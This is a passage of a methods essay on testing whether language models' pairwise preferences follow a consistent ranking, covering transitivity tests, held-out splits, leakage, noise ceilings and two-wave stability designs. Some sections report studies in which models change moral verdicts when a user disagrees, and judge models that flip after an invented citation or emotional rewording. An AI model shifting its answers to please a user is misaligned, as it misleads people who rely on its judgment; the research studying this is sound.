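Chawla and colleagues asked whether a single noisy ordering could explain the choices of seven open-weight models. Each task covered all 1,225 pairs of 50 items. Two tasks, choosing the funnier joke and which pedestrian to sacrifice to a runaway car, had no right answer. The other two, choosing the larger US city and the radioactive isotope with the longer half-life, had one.

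Their score is the average shortfall from strong stochastic transitivity,

D = the mean of max(0, max(p(i, j), p(j, k)) − p(i, k)) over all triples.

Here p(i, j) is the share of replies in which item i beat item j. Within each triple, i has the highest average share of wins against all the others, and k has the lowest. The example with 80, 70 and 60 per cent contributes 0.20.

They then tested D against a single noisy ordering in four steps:

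1. Calculate each item's average share of wins against all the others.
2. Fit a curve that predicts a pair's result from the gap between the two averages. The curve can have any shape, as long as it never falls when the gap grows.
3. Use the curve to simulate 1,000 sets of replies, with as many replies per pair as in the real data.
4. Count how many simulated sets have a D at least as large as the real one.

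The test rejected the single noisy ordering in nearly all combinations of model and task. To check whether pooling different prompts and option orders caused this, Chawla and colleagues repeated the test separately for each of the eight combinations of prompt version and option order. The excess violations remained, so pooling can't be the whole explanation.

Significant violations may still be small. The next table gives the median excess (the real D minus the average simulated D) over the eight combinations for two of the tasks. The number of orderings comes from a mixture model that Chawla and colleagues fitted to the pooled replies.

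| Model | Moral choices: excess | Moral choices: orderings | City sizes: excess | City sizes: orderings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 0.078 | 4.9 | 0.017 | 3.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.086 | 1.9 | 0.024 | 1.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.033 | 1.0 | 0.011 | 1.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.026 | 3.9 | 0.017 | 2.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.092 | 2.4 | 0.063 | 4.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.039 | 2.8 | 0.030 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 0.086 | 2.9 | 0.0002 | 1.1 |

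An excess of 0.092 means the average triple fell short by about nine percentage points more than a single noisy ordering would predict. The excess for Qwen 3.6 35B on city sizes is statistically significant but close to zero.

The mixture model assumes that a language model has several orderings and draws one at random for each reply. The probability of picking item i over item j under ordering k is

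α(k)/2 + (1 − α(k)) × P(k),

where α(k) is the chance that the model just flips a coin, and P(k) is the Bradley–Terry probability from that ordering's strengths. The overall probability is the average over the orderings, weighted by how often the model uses each one. The number of orderings in the table also takes account of these weights. Two equally common orderings count as 2, while a 90–10 split counts as about 1.4.

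A model that switches between several preference orderings can produce a cycle even though each ordering is consistent. If it follows the ordering A, B, C in a third of its replies, B, C, A in another third and C, A, B in the rest, it picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each two thirds of the time. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox for voters in the eighteenth century.

On held-out pairs, the mixture predicted the observed shares at least as well as single-ordering models did for most combinations of AI model and task. The gains were largest for moral choices and half-lives, and small or absent for jokes and city sizes. Predicting held-out pairs well is better evidence for a mixture than fitting the original data more closely, because extra orderings always make a model more flexible.

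The evidence for several orderings is still weaker than the evidence against a single one. In eight of the 28 combinations, the mixture model needed only one ordering. Gemma 4 31B's moral choices are an example, even though their excess was 0.033. Something other than a mixture may be causing the violations in these cases. The test may also reject a single ordering too readily, because it uses average wins to approximate the true strengths, which works best when the strengths are close together. Researchers who adopt the test should first run it on data simulated from one known ordering and count the false rejections.

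The highest counts are also uncertain. The mixture model allowed at most five orderings, and in simulations it recovered five less reliably than smaller numbers. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that the mixture model can't distinguish several orderings from noise that affects related items together, and that they have no independent evidence that the orderings exist inside the AI models.

A model that produces several orderings may not have several sets of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B's most common ordering ranked Denver 41st by population among the 50 cities, while two others ranked it third. Denver is the 19th largest US city. The model seems to be inconsistent about a fact, and similar factual confusion could produce some of the orderings in moral choices or jokes.

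### How far the two results conflict

One set of answers could support both studies, even though they appear to disagree. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C in 70 per cent of its replies and B, C, A in the other 30 per cent. It picks A over B 70 per cent of the time, B over C every time, and A over C 70 per cent of the time. The majority choices match the first ranking, so there are no cycles and a fitted ranking can predict every winner. Yet A beats C 30 percentage points less often than strong stochastic transitivity requires.

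The low cycle rates and high accuracy that Mazeika and colleagues report therefore can't rule out a second ranking, but GPT-4o's average confidence of 90.3 per cent limits how common one could be. A second ranking unrelated to the first would disagree with it on about half of all pairs. If that disagreement were the only source of mixed answers, the second ranking could produce about a fifth of the replies.

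A ranking can predict most winners even when some winning margins are too small for any single noisy ordering to produce. So the violations Chawla and colleagues found don't show that the choices are random or that a ranking predicts them badly.

Chawla and colleagues' test also doesn't directly reject the model that Mazeika and colleagues used. The test assumes that only the gap between two strengths matters, and Chawla and colleagues describe the model as having the same noise for every option. In fact, the model gives each outcome its own variance, which allows some violations of strong stochastic transitivity. Violations like the 60 per cent example would still count against the model, but the average shortfall doesn't separate them from milder ones.

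The two studies also tested mostly different models. Qwen 2.5 14B appears in both, but the seven models that Chawla and colleagues tested are much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest in the earlier study. The items differed too, and fifty pedestrians are probably harder to rank than 500 outcomes that range from a coffee mug to a global disaster.

A direct comparison would apply both analyses to the same replies. Mazeika and colleagues have released their code and data. If these include the reply counts for each pair, another team could calculate the average shortfall for GPT-4o and compare it with the average shortfall in data simulated from the fitted Thurstonian model, including its separate variances. A larger shortfall in the real replies would show that a single ordering can't fully account for them, even with the flexibility that separate variances add.

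## Testing predictions on held-out choices

A fitted ranking partly reflects noise in the choices used to fit it, so researchers have to test its accuracy on held-out choices. In *How AI Systems Think About Education*, Autenrieth (2026) asked GPT-5.1 to choose between pairs drawn from 144 teaching scenarios and reported that a Thurstonian model matched its choices in 92.79 per cent of pairs. The model had been fitted to all 10,296 pairs, so this figure shows how well it fits choices it had already seen. Each scenario appeared in 143 pairs, so fitting noise probably didn't raise the accuracy much, but confirming that would require a test on held-out choices.

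### From held-out repeats to a later wave

How much a correct prediction shows depends on what the researchers hold out. The table runs roughly from the easiest test to the hardest.

| Held out | Example from the city study | What correct predictions show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats | Two of the ten replies to each question | The model answers the same question the same way |
| Pairs | Every reply about Lisbon and Oslo | Choices between other cities carry over to this pair |
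| Options | Every pair that includes Lisbon | Facts about Lisbon, or a few choices involving it, are enough to place it in the ranking |
| Wordings | Every question that asks which city is "more appealing" | The ranking doesn't depend on one phrase |
| Later wave | New questions six months later | The ranking lasts |

Predicting held-out repeats of a pair doesn't test whether the model's choices follow a ranking. A model could choose at random the first time it sees each pair and then always repeat that choice. Its first choice between Lisbon and Oslo would perfectly predict the next nine, but its choices between other pairs of cities wouldn't help predict which of the two it picks.

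The order of the last three rows can change. If the snapshot hasn't changed and the temperature is 0, predicting answers to the same questions six months later is barely harder than predicting repeats. A later wave is a demanding test when it also includes new pairs or when the provider has replaced the model. *Evaluation of knowledge graph embedding approaches for drug-drug interaction prediction* used a later-in-time test as well as tests on new drugs, and recommends the tests on new drugs when no later data exist.

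### Splitting 50 options

Fifty options make 1,225 pairs. If researchers hold out ten options, the pairs fall into three groups.

| Pair | Number | Strengths known from the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Two training options | 40 × 39 / 2 = 780 | Both |
| One training option and one new option | 40 × 10 = 400 | One |
| Two new options | 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 | Neither |

Researchers can also set aside some of the 780 training pairs, so that a single data set allows an easy, a medium and a hard test. They should report the three accuracies separately.

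A Bradley–Terry model represents each option only by a single strength, so it has no basis for predicting the 45 new pairs, in which both options are new. It can still do well on the 400 mixed pairs, which each match a training option with a new one. Suppose the researchers treat every new option as average and predict that a training option will win if it is in the top half of the ranking. If the language model follows a strict ranking, they will be right about 75 per cent of the time without knowing anything about the new options. On the new pairs, the same method is right only half the time, because it treats both options as average.

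To predict choices between new options, researchers need either descriptive features of the options or a few anchor comparisons. If they use features, such as a city's climate, size and cost, they estimate how these relate to strength among the 40 training options, then use that relationship to predict the strength of the ten new options. *The shape of individual differences in judgment* (2026) handles new items this way, with a regression fitted only to the training items. In anchor comparisons, the language model compares each new option with a few training options of known strength. Five anchors per new option would use 50 of the mixed pairs, leaving 350 mixed pairs and 45 new pairs for testing. Anchors are easier to obtain than good features, but successful predictions from them support a weaker claim because the fit already includes some choices about every option.

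Biologists had the same problem predicting which pairs of proteins interact. In *A flaw in the typical evaluation scheme for pair-input computational predictions*, Park and Marcotte (2012) divided test pairs by whether both proteins, one or neither had appeared in training. According to *SPRINT*, a later paper on protein interactions, earlier tests had consisted almost entirely of pairs in which both proteins had appeared in training. In a large database of human proteins, such pairs made up only 19.2 per cent of the total. Pairs that include new proteins can be much harder to predict. *Predicting protein-protein interactions via multivariate mutual information of protein sequences* reports a score of 0.82 on yeast proteins in ordinary tests, but about 0.6 when one or both proteins were new (0.5 is chance).

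### How held-out answers leak into the fit

Leakage occurs when the fitting process uses information about the held-out answers. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) describes four sources of leakage: preprocessing, feature construction, overlap between the fitting and held-out data, and contamination over time.

Overlap between the fit and the test is the most common danger in a preference study, because each pair produces many replies. If a script assigns individual replies to the fit or the test at random, almost every test reply will come from a pair that also has replies in the fit. For a model that chooses at random once for each pair and then repeats that choice, a table of past answers would score 100 per cent, and a Bradley–Terry ranking of the 25 cities would score 62 per cent by fitting the random choices. Holding out whole pairs in both orders, as the city plan does, lowers both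 scores to 50 per cent.

Near-duplicate options are harder to spot. *bioLeak* (2026) found nearly identical samples in separate public data sets of biological measurements, so even holding out an entire study didn't guarantee an independent test. In a preference study, a pair containing "a week in Lisbon" in the fitting data would reveal the answer to a held-out pair containing "seven days in Lisbon". Many of Zhou and Ackerman's options differed only in the number of lives saved, which probably made some held-out pairs easy to predict. However, accuracy was also high for policies, which had no such numbers. Researchers should group near-duplicates before splitting the data, then hold out whole groups.

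Researchers' own decisions can also cause leakage. If they try twenty features on all the data, keep the best five and only then hold out some options, they have already used the held-out answers to choose the features. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* cites work from 2002 in which this mistake severely biased error estimates in gene expression studies.

Adaptive pair selection, in which each round of answers decides which pairs come next, can compromise the held-out test and make a ranking look more reliable than it is. The test is compromised if the selection program has seen the answers to pairs that later go into it, because those answers have shaped the fit. Researchers in educational assessment know the second problem from comparative judgement, where examiners compare essays in pairs. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations in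 which random data produced reliability above 0.8, on a scale where 1 is perfect. A likely reason is that an essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then compared mostly with other early winners, and rarely with the weak essays that could show it was lucky.

Real examiners' judgements showed a similar inflation in reliability. *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement* (Vitello and Bramley, 2017) reports a reliability of 0.97 from adaptive pairing, but only 0.82 when judges compared every pair in a subset of the same essays. A separate non-adaptive study had a reliability of 0.70, yet its scale agreed slightly better with the principal examiner's marks. *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) reports that such concerns led one company to make its pairing less adaptive and another to stop investigating adaptive pairing.

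Adaptive selection can still be useful for gathering training data. *Consensus and fragmentation in academic publication preferences* (2026) used data from about 300 people who had compared every pair of the publication venues they had selected. Comparisons taken in the order chosen by the study's pairing program predicted the remaining ones better than the same number taken in random order. Researchers can safely use adaptive selection if they draw the held-out pairs at random before the first request and don't give the selection program the answers to them. Zhou and Ackerman, for example, set aside a fixed 5 per cent of pairs and sampled adaptively from the rest.

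### The noise ceiling

Suppose a model gives its usual answer to each question 90 per cent of the time. A predictor that always picks the usual answer will be right 90 per cent of the time. No predictor can beat this limit, called the noise ceiling, on average, because there is no way to tell from the question when the model will give the other answer.

Repeat agreement is lower than the ceiling. Two replies match if both give the usual answer (0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81) or both give the other one (0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01), so they agree only 82 per cent of the time. If all questions are equally noisy, researchers can convert repeat agreement a into the ceiling c with

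c = [1 + √(2a − 1)] / 2.

For a = 0.82, this gives 0.90. The formula overestimates the ceiling when some questions get noisier answers than others, as is usually the case. If a model always repeats itself on half the pairs and answers at random on the other half, its average agreement is 0.75. The formula then gives a ceiling of 0.85, but the true ceiling is 0.75.

It is safer to estimate the ceiling for each pair and average the results. Researchers can find the most common answer in half of a pair's replies and count how often the other half match it. With few replies, this slightly underestimates the ceiling, because the most common answer in the first half is sometimes not the model's usual one. The majority share of all the replies would be too high, since it averages above 0.50 even when the model picks either option with equal chance. *The shape of individual differences in judgment*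 similarly used the agreement between two halves of a person's data as a ceiling for predicting that person's judgements.

The ceiling also depends on what the researchers are predicting. If a pair's usual answer comes up 60 per cent of the time, the ceiling for predicting one reply is 60 per cent. The ceiling for predicting the majority of 21 replies is about 83 per cent, because much of the noise cancels out. The repeated questions used to estimate the ceiling also have to match the test questions. The estimate will be too high if the repeats show the options in one order but the test mixes both orders, or if the repeats use easy pairs and the test uses hard ones.

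### Baselines, calibration and log loss

An accuracy of 80 per cent may be close to the ceiling and still be unimpressive if a trivial rule gets 78 per cent. Every held-out test should therefore include simple baselines built only from the training data.

The order of the options can affect which one a model chooses. In *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026), a language model chose between ways of running a hospital emergency department. The study predicted these choices with a statistical model that included a term for option order, then compared its predictions with those of a benchmark that used only the order. If the two predict equally well, the descriptions of the options have not improved the predictions.

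Another baseline predicts choices from one obvious feature. Autenrieth's 144 scenarios came in three versions, with 48 that followed a teaching principle, 48 that were neutral and 48 that contradicted the principle. If GPT-5.1 always preferred the first version to the second and the second to the third, a rule based only on the version would be right on about 84 per cent of all pairs, assuming it guessed half of the pairs within a version correctly. The 92.79 per cent figure is less striking when compared with this baseline.

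A third baseline predicts that the option with the higher share of wins in training will win again. An equivalent rule has cast doubt on a good deal of work in biology. Ahmadian, Paoli and Montazeri (2026), in *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction*, tested programs that predict which drugs act on which proteins. A rule that used only how often each protein appeared in positive examples, and ignored the drug, performed about as well as the most advanced programs. They then built test sets in which each drug and protein had roughly equal numbers of positive and negative examples. On these sets, simple rules like this one fell close to chance, and the performance of MIDTI, a leading program, also dropped sharply.

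If one ranking explains the model's choices, some options generally win, so predicting choices from each option's share of wins isn't a shortcut in the same sense here. But a richer model, such as the mixture of orderings that Chawla and colleagues fitted, has to predict better than this baseline. The most informative test pairs have options with similar shares of wins, because those shares give the baseline little basis for a prediction.

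Calibration measures whether the predicted probabilities match how often the predictions come true, which accuracy does not measure. About 90 per cent of the replies predicted with 90 per cent confidence should occur. Log loss combines accuracy and calibration in one number. It is the average of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the fitted model gave to the actual reply. A prediction made with probability 0.9 has a loss of 0.11 if it is right and 2.30 if it is wrong, while a prediction of 0.5 always has a loss of 0.69. If the fitted model gives a probability of 0.9 to an option that is chosen only 60 per cent of the time, its average loss is 0.98, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by predicting 0.5.

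### Intervals that resample options

Suppose a feature model gets 36 of the 45 new pairs right. The 95% Wilson interval for this accuracy of 0.80 is 0.66 to 0.89, but it assumes that the 45 results are independent. They aren't, because the pairs are drawn from only ten options, and misjudging one option can make the model wrong on all nine pairs that include it.

Researchers can allow for this with a bootstrap that resamples options:

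1. Draw ten options from the ten held-out ones, with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Count each pair as many times as the draw contains it. If Lisbon appears twice and Oslo three times, their pair counts six times.
3. Calculate the accuracy, ignoring any option paired with itself.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the middle 95 per cent of the results.

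*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) applies the same principle. Its 300 comparisons came from 75 combinations of student and question. Its bootstrap resampled the combinations because all comparisons within a combination share the same student and question.

Ten options are too few for any trustworthy interval. If the researchers divide the 50 options into five groups of ten and hold out each group in turn, every option is treated as new once, and the number of new pairs rises from 45 to 225.

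### Eight models and 200 films

The film study by Jee and Shaw combines several consistency checks with a held-out test. They chose 80 films from an aggregate list of critics' rankings, 80 from a list of the highest-grossing films, and the 40 that were on both. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four developers: Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6; GPT-5.4 Nano and GPT-5.4; Mistral Small 3.2 and Large 3; and Qwen2.5-Turbo and Plus. Each model made 20,000 comparisons.

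All eight models favoured the critics' films over the purely commercial ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 65.6 per cent of comparisons and GPT-5.4 in 87.8 per cent. The larger model from each developer chose the critics' films more often than the smaller one. *Spirited Away* and *The Godfather* were among the highest-ranked films overall, and *The Angry Birds Movie* was near the bottom.

Before the analysis, Jee and Shaw had set pass marks for three of their five checks.

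| Check | Pass mark | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of ten identical requests that got the majority answer | 0.95 | 0.959 to 1.000 |
| Average correlation between rankings from five runs | 0.80 | 0.831 to 0.925 |
| Average correlation between rankings from three wordings (four larger models) | 0.80 | 0.843 to 0.884 |
| Share of triples that formed a cycle | None | 3.8 to 12.7% |
| Held-out accuracy | None | 0.689 to 0.830 |

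Every model tested passed the first three. The fourth wording, about recommending a film to a general audience, produced rankings that correlated with the others at only about 0.26 to 0.31. A ranking fitted to "prefer" would therefore predict the models' recommendations poorly.

For the cycle check, Jee and Shaw compared each model's choices with coin flips and with choices simulated from the model's fitted Bradley–Terry strengths. The simulated choices produced cycles in 16.1 to 19.9 per cent of triples, and all eight models produced fewer. Jee and Shaw conclude that the choices were more coherent than the Bradley–Terry model assumes. This is true of these replies, but the temperature setting probably explains part of it. The simulation treats each comparison as a random draw, whereas a model at temperature 0 that leans 60–40 towards one film picks it every time.

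For the held-out test, Jee and Shaw divided the pairs into five groups. They fitted the strengths to four groups and predicted the choices in the fifth, repeating this until they had tested every group. The raw accuracies ranged from 0.689 to 0.830. They also calculated the highest accuracy that each model's response consistency would allow, and the fitted strengths achieved 82 to 90 per cent of it.

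That ratio makes the result look better than it is, because coin flips would also reach a large part of any ceiling. The model with an accuracy of 0.689 had a ratio between 82 and 90 per cent, so its ceiling must have been between about 0.77 and 0.84. Coin flips would reach 60 to 65 per cent of that ceiling. The fitted strengths covered between 56 and 71 per cent of the distance from chance to the ceiling.

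The accuracies should also be compared with a baseline rule that uses only which list or lists each film came from, and picks at random when both films came from the same group. This rule would be right about 60 per cent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 69 per cent for GPT-5.4, assuming the reported win rates would hold if the comparisons were spread evenly over all pairs. The individual film strengths probably improve on this rule, but perhaps by less than a comparison with 50 per cent would suggest.

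### Why identical replies went with lower accuracy

Three of the models gave the same answer every time in 400 repeated calls, but no model's held-out accuracy was above 0.83. These results are compatible because a model can repeat every answer without following a ranking. For example, it could choose at random within each pair of options and then give the same answer whenever it sees that pair again.

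The ceilings suggest that the repeat check missed much of the inconsistency. If Jee and Shaw had based the ceilings on the repeat check, none would be below 0.959, but at least one was no higher than about 0.84, so they must have used a broader kind of consistency. This probably includes consistency across option orders, since they randomised the order on every request in the main study and the fitted strengths can't predict choices that depend on position.

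Claude Haiku 4.5 fits this explanation. It was one of the three perfectly repeatable models, but its rankings varied most from run to run. If identical requests always get identical replies, two runs can differ only because they used different pairs of films or showed the films in a different order. In the study by Rios-Sialer and colleagues, Haiku also had a strong tendency to choose options by their position.

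Much of the shortfall probably comes from the choice of pairs. After a first phase that aimed for at least 15 comparisons per film, Jee and Shaw favoured pairs of similar strength, which are the hardest to predict. Suppose a ranking gets 95 per cent of lopsided pairs right and 65 per cent of close ones. Its accuracy is 89 per cent if 80 per cent of the test pairs are lopsided, but 74 per cent if only 30 per cent are, with the same ranking and language model. The simulated cycle rates suggest that most of the films compared were close, because strengths that were far apart would have produced cycle rates far below 16 to 20 per cent. Close pairs also lower the ceiling on accuracy, since the few replies that varied in the repeat check came mainly from films with similar strengths.

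The adaptive design therefore makes the film study's accuracies hard to compare with others, such as those of Mazeika and colleagues, whose list contained many easy pairs. It also means that the selection program had already used the answers to the test pairs. Jee and Shaw point to the agreement between the five runs as evidence that adaptive selection didn't drive the rankings. The agreement suggests that the rankings weren't due to luck in any one run, but all five runs used the same selection rule, so any bias in the rule would appear in each.

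Another team could distinguish between these explanations by drawing 500 of the 19,900 possible film pairs at random before the first request, hiding them from the selection program, and asking about each pair five times in each order. This would take 5,000 requests per model, a quarter of the original number. Adaptive selection would not affect the accuracy measured on those pairs, and the team could use the same replies to estimate the noise ceiling for those pairs and the share of choices that depend on order.

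## Testing whether the consistency score predicts later choices

A held-out test shows whether a fitted ranking can predict choices, but it doesn't test whether the consistency score can. Readers tend to take a score of 0.90 to mean that the model will mostly answer the same way next month. To test this, researchers have to check whether the pairs that scored high keep their answers more often than the pairs that scored low.

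A study can fail one of these tests and pass the other. For example, a model could choose at random each time on half the pairs, and repeat an arbitrary first choice on the rest. No ranking could then predict its choices on new pairs, but its repeat agreement would show almost exactly which choices recur.

### A score frozen before the second wave

The test needs two waves of data. In the city study, it could run as follows:

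1. In the first wave, ask about each of the 240 fitted pairs ten times in each order at the default temperature. Record the city that wins most of the 20 replies, and use its share as the pair's score.
2. Freeze the scores by publishing a hash of the file before sending any new request.
3. Some weeks later, ask the same questions again in fresh requests to the same snapshot, with control prompts to detect drift.
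4. Count a pair as having kept its answer if the same city wins most of the new replies. A tie counts as a failure.

Suppose 100 pairs score high (the same city won at least 18 of the 20 replies), 100 score low (13 or fewer) and 40 fall in between. In the second wave, 92 of the high-scoring pairs keep their answer and 61 of the low-scoring pairs do. The difference is 31 percentage points, with a standard error of

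√(0.92 × 0.08 / 100 + 0.61 × 0.39 / 100) ≈ 0.056.

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a margin of about 11 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 20 to 42. The interval should probably be wider, because the formula treats the pairs as independent even though they share only 25 cities.

If the model hasn't changed, both waves draw replies from the same probabilities, so some difference is almost guaranteed. It is more surprising that eight high-scoring pairs didn't keep their earlier answer. Even an answer with a true share of just 75 per cent would fail to win a majority of 20 new replies only about 1.4 per cent of the time. Eight failures in 100 suggest that something changed between the waves, and the researchers should check the control prompts before they interpret the 31-point difference.

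### Separating the score from strength and position

A pair may get a high consistency score simply because the model ranks one option far above the other. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) had six models judge which of two school texts was easier to understand, then repeat the judgment with the order swapped. GPT-5.4 mini chose the same text both times for 66 per cent of the pairs that human ratings placed closest together and 96 per cent of those furthest apart. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) found the same tendency in forced choices between values. Eight models answered five variants of each dilemma at temperature 0, and all five answers agreed in 57 to 69 per cent of cases. Agreement was highest when the two values were far apart, such as hedonism and concern for everyone's welfare.

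If the score only measures the gap between the strengths, it adds nothing to the fitted preference model. The next table groups the 200 invented pairs by the size of that gap.

| Pairs that kept their answer | Wide gap | Narrow gap | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | 86 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 92 of 100 |
| Low score | 9 of 10 | 52 of 90 | 61 of 100 |

Among pairs with a wide gap, the rates are 96 and 90 per cent. Among pairs with a narrow gap, they are 60 and 58 per cent. Most of the 31-point difference therefore came from the gap. But two of the cells contain only ten pairs, so these data can't rule out a moderate effect of the score. Researchers who expect this overlap should enlarge the second wave by adding many pairs with similar gaps and different scores.

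A model's habit of choosing by position can also produce a difference. If a model always answers "A" and the researchers ask about each pair in both orders, every pair is tied in both waves. Each pair then scores low and counts as having lost its answer, even though the model gave the same letter every time. If the researchers had asked in only one order, each pair would have scored 1.00 and kept its answer.

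A logistic regression can take account of both. It uses all 240 pairs and estimates the probability P that a pair keeps its answer:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = b₀ + b₁ × score + b₂ × strength gap + b₃ × order effect.

The order effect is the absolute difference between a city's share of replies when it comes first and when it comes second. To calculate the strength gap for a pair, researchers should fit the ranking without that pair's replies, which would otherwise enter both the score and the gap. The score adds information if the interval for b₁ lies above zero. That could happen when choices don't follow a single ranking, for instance if a model reliably prefers Lisbon to Oslo even though the two do equally well against other cities.

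### Reused answers and flat scores

Using first-wave replies as the outcome can produce a large effect where none exists. Suppose a model flips a coin for every reply and the researchers collect ten replies per pair. In about 11 per cent of the pairs, one city will win at least eight of the ten by luck. If the researchers call these pairs high-scoring and then calculate the favourite's share of the same replies, they will find 82 per cent for this group and 60 per cent for the others. In new replies, both figures would be 50 per cent. Pooling equal numbers of old and new replies would still leave a false difference of about 11 points.

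Using the same runs to select questionnaire items and calculate their reliability doesn't always make a practical difference. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) selected items using one set of runs, then recalculated their reliability from separate runs. The coefficients ranged from 0.930 to 0.974 in the first calculation and from 0.931 to 0.972 in the second, but establishing that reuse had made little difference required the separate runs.

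A consistency score also can't distinguish the choices that will last from those that won't when nearly every pair has the same score. This can easily happen at temperature 0. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare 50 pairs of answers ten times each at that setting. It gave the same verdict all ten times for 40 pairs. On the other ten, two runs disagreed about a third of the time. A score based on repeated runs could therefore separate those ten pairs from the rest, but could not distinguish among the 40. In a larger test, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed only 0.13 per cent of its verdicts between runs, so such a score would barely vary. Ayyagari notes that a host may also return some stored replies instead of running the model again, which would make the verdicts look more stable than they are.

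Raising the temperature to the default or recording the probability of each answer restores some variation. The second wave needs variation too, so some answers must differ from the first wave. If the model gives the same answer for every pair, the researchers learn that its choices last, but not whether the score can predict which ones will.

### The nearest evidence on language models

Nobody appears to have published a study that runs this two-wave test on a language model's preferences. The closest studies are of moral verdicts and judgements of quality, and in most of them the researchers changed something between the first answer and the second.

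In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) asked models whether the action in each of 240 short moral stories was wrong or acceptable. They collected 21 answers per story, then replayed the conversation with an added line in which the user disagreed, and again without that line as a matched control. They compared stories that got the same answer all 21 times with stories where at least four answers differed from the majority. When the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently, the models' verdicts shifted about 40 points more on the divided stories than on the unanimous ones, with an interval of 35 to 45. With a milder challenge, the difference was about 37 points.

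So a score from earlier answers did predict which verdicts would change, but a perfect score did not guarantee that a verdict would hold. Claude Sonnet 5's answers shifted by 17.5 points even on stories where its earlier answers had been unanimous. Because most stories were unanimous, they accounted for about half of the total shift in the models that shifted most. Even 21 matching answers are compatible with a model giving the other answer up to 13 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 5's answers did not shift at any level of earlier agreement, so there were no shifts for its score to predict.

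In the experiment's control, models changed their verdict less often than they would have if each answer had been independent, because the transcript still contained their first answer. A second wave therefore has to use fresh requests. When Huang and Zhang put a model's own minority answer into the transcript, nine of the ten models in the main comparison moved strongly back towards their usual answer, almost regardless of what the user said. Researchers who compare the second wave with a single reply from the first may mistake this return to the usual answer for a change of preference.

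*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) reports the study closest to the regression above. It tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Each model chose the better of two responses, then chose again after the researchers added something that shouldn't matter, such as a claim that most people preferred one response. In most of the tests, 30 per cent of the verdicts with a probability below 0.6 changed, compared with 3 per cent of those above 0.9. The odds of a change roughly halved with each additional 0.1 of probability, after adjusting for the model, the type of test, the item, the relative length of the responses and whether the first verdict was correct.

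Repeat agreement would have been a poor predictor here, because six of the eight models repeated more than 99.7 per cent of their verdicts on one of the two sets of questions. The probabilities still varied, and they predicted changes. But they failed to predict them in two tests, where rewriting a response in an emotional tone, or adding an invented citation to the better response, reversed even confident verdicts.

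*Who Flips?* (2026) likewise reports that models whose first answers expressed more uncertainty were more likely to change them after a counterargument. These results make it plausible that a pair-level score would predict later preferences. But they measure resistance to a new cue, and a model might make the same choice every time it is asked an identical question over a month, yet change it after one opposing remark.

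### People asked the same question again

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) ran the repeated-wave design on people. They asked participants, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, which of two patients should receive a kidney. In the larger of their two studies, 52 people gave their usual answer about 99 per cent of the time when nearly everyone agreed on the patient, and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on three controversial pairs. For the controversial pairs, answers were more stable when a fitted model assigned the two patients priorities that were further apart (a correlation of 0.43). A stability score for these people would therefore partly measure the gap between the options.

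Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise with 404 people who completed three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the question. The researchers sorted participants by how stable their answers were and by how much a model fitted to one session agreed with a model fitted to the next. They also trained a predictive model on each person's choices and tested it on held-out choices. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. For the unstable group, errors also increased as more time passed after training, and the increase was clear in three of four comparisons.

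Keswani and colleagues sorted people using all the sessions, including those that supplied the test choices, so this result doesn't show that instability forecasts poor prediction. Someone whose choices shifted in the fourth session could be classed as unstable because of that shift, which would also count as a prediction error. Unstable people also have a lower noise ceiling, so even the best possible model would predict their choices less accurately. Keswani and colleagues could use their data to test the forecast by sorting people on the first two sessions and testing predictions only on the later ones.

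A much smaller study, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), does keep the order right. People compared pairs of chatbot replies and said whether one was much better or slightly better, or whether the two were about the same. Ten of them judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers.

| First judgement | Same reply preferred three days later | Share |
|---|---|---|
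| Much better | 34 of 46 | 74% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 59% |
| Both | 51 of 75 | 68% |

The difference is in the expected direction, and the researchers used only the "much better" judgements in their later tests. But the evidence for it is weak. The 15-point gap has a 95 per cent interval from about −7 to 37, even before allowing for the fact that all 75 judgements came from only ten people.

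### Comparing models instead of pairs

Researchers may also ask whether more consistent models keep more of their answers. This is a separate question, and a study with thousands of replies may have only a handful of data points with which to answer it. Suppose seven models each complete both waves, and the correlation between their average score and the share of pairs they keep is 0.75. The usual interval for a correlation r from n models starts by converting it to

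z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

which has a standard error of 1 / √(n − 3). Here z is 0.97 and the standard error is 0.5. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors and converting back gives an interval from about zero to 0.96. With 20 models, the same correlation would have an interval from 0.46 to 0.90. Several models from one developer add less information than their number suggests, because they tend to resemble each other.

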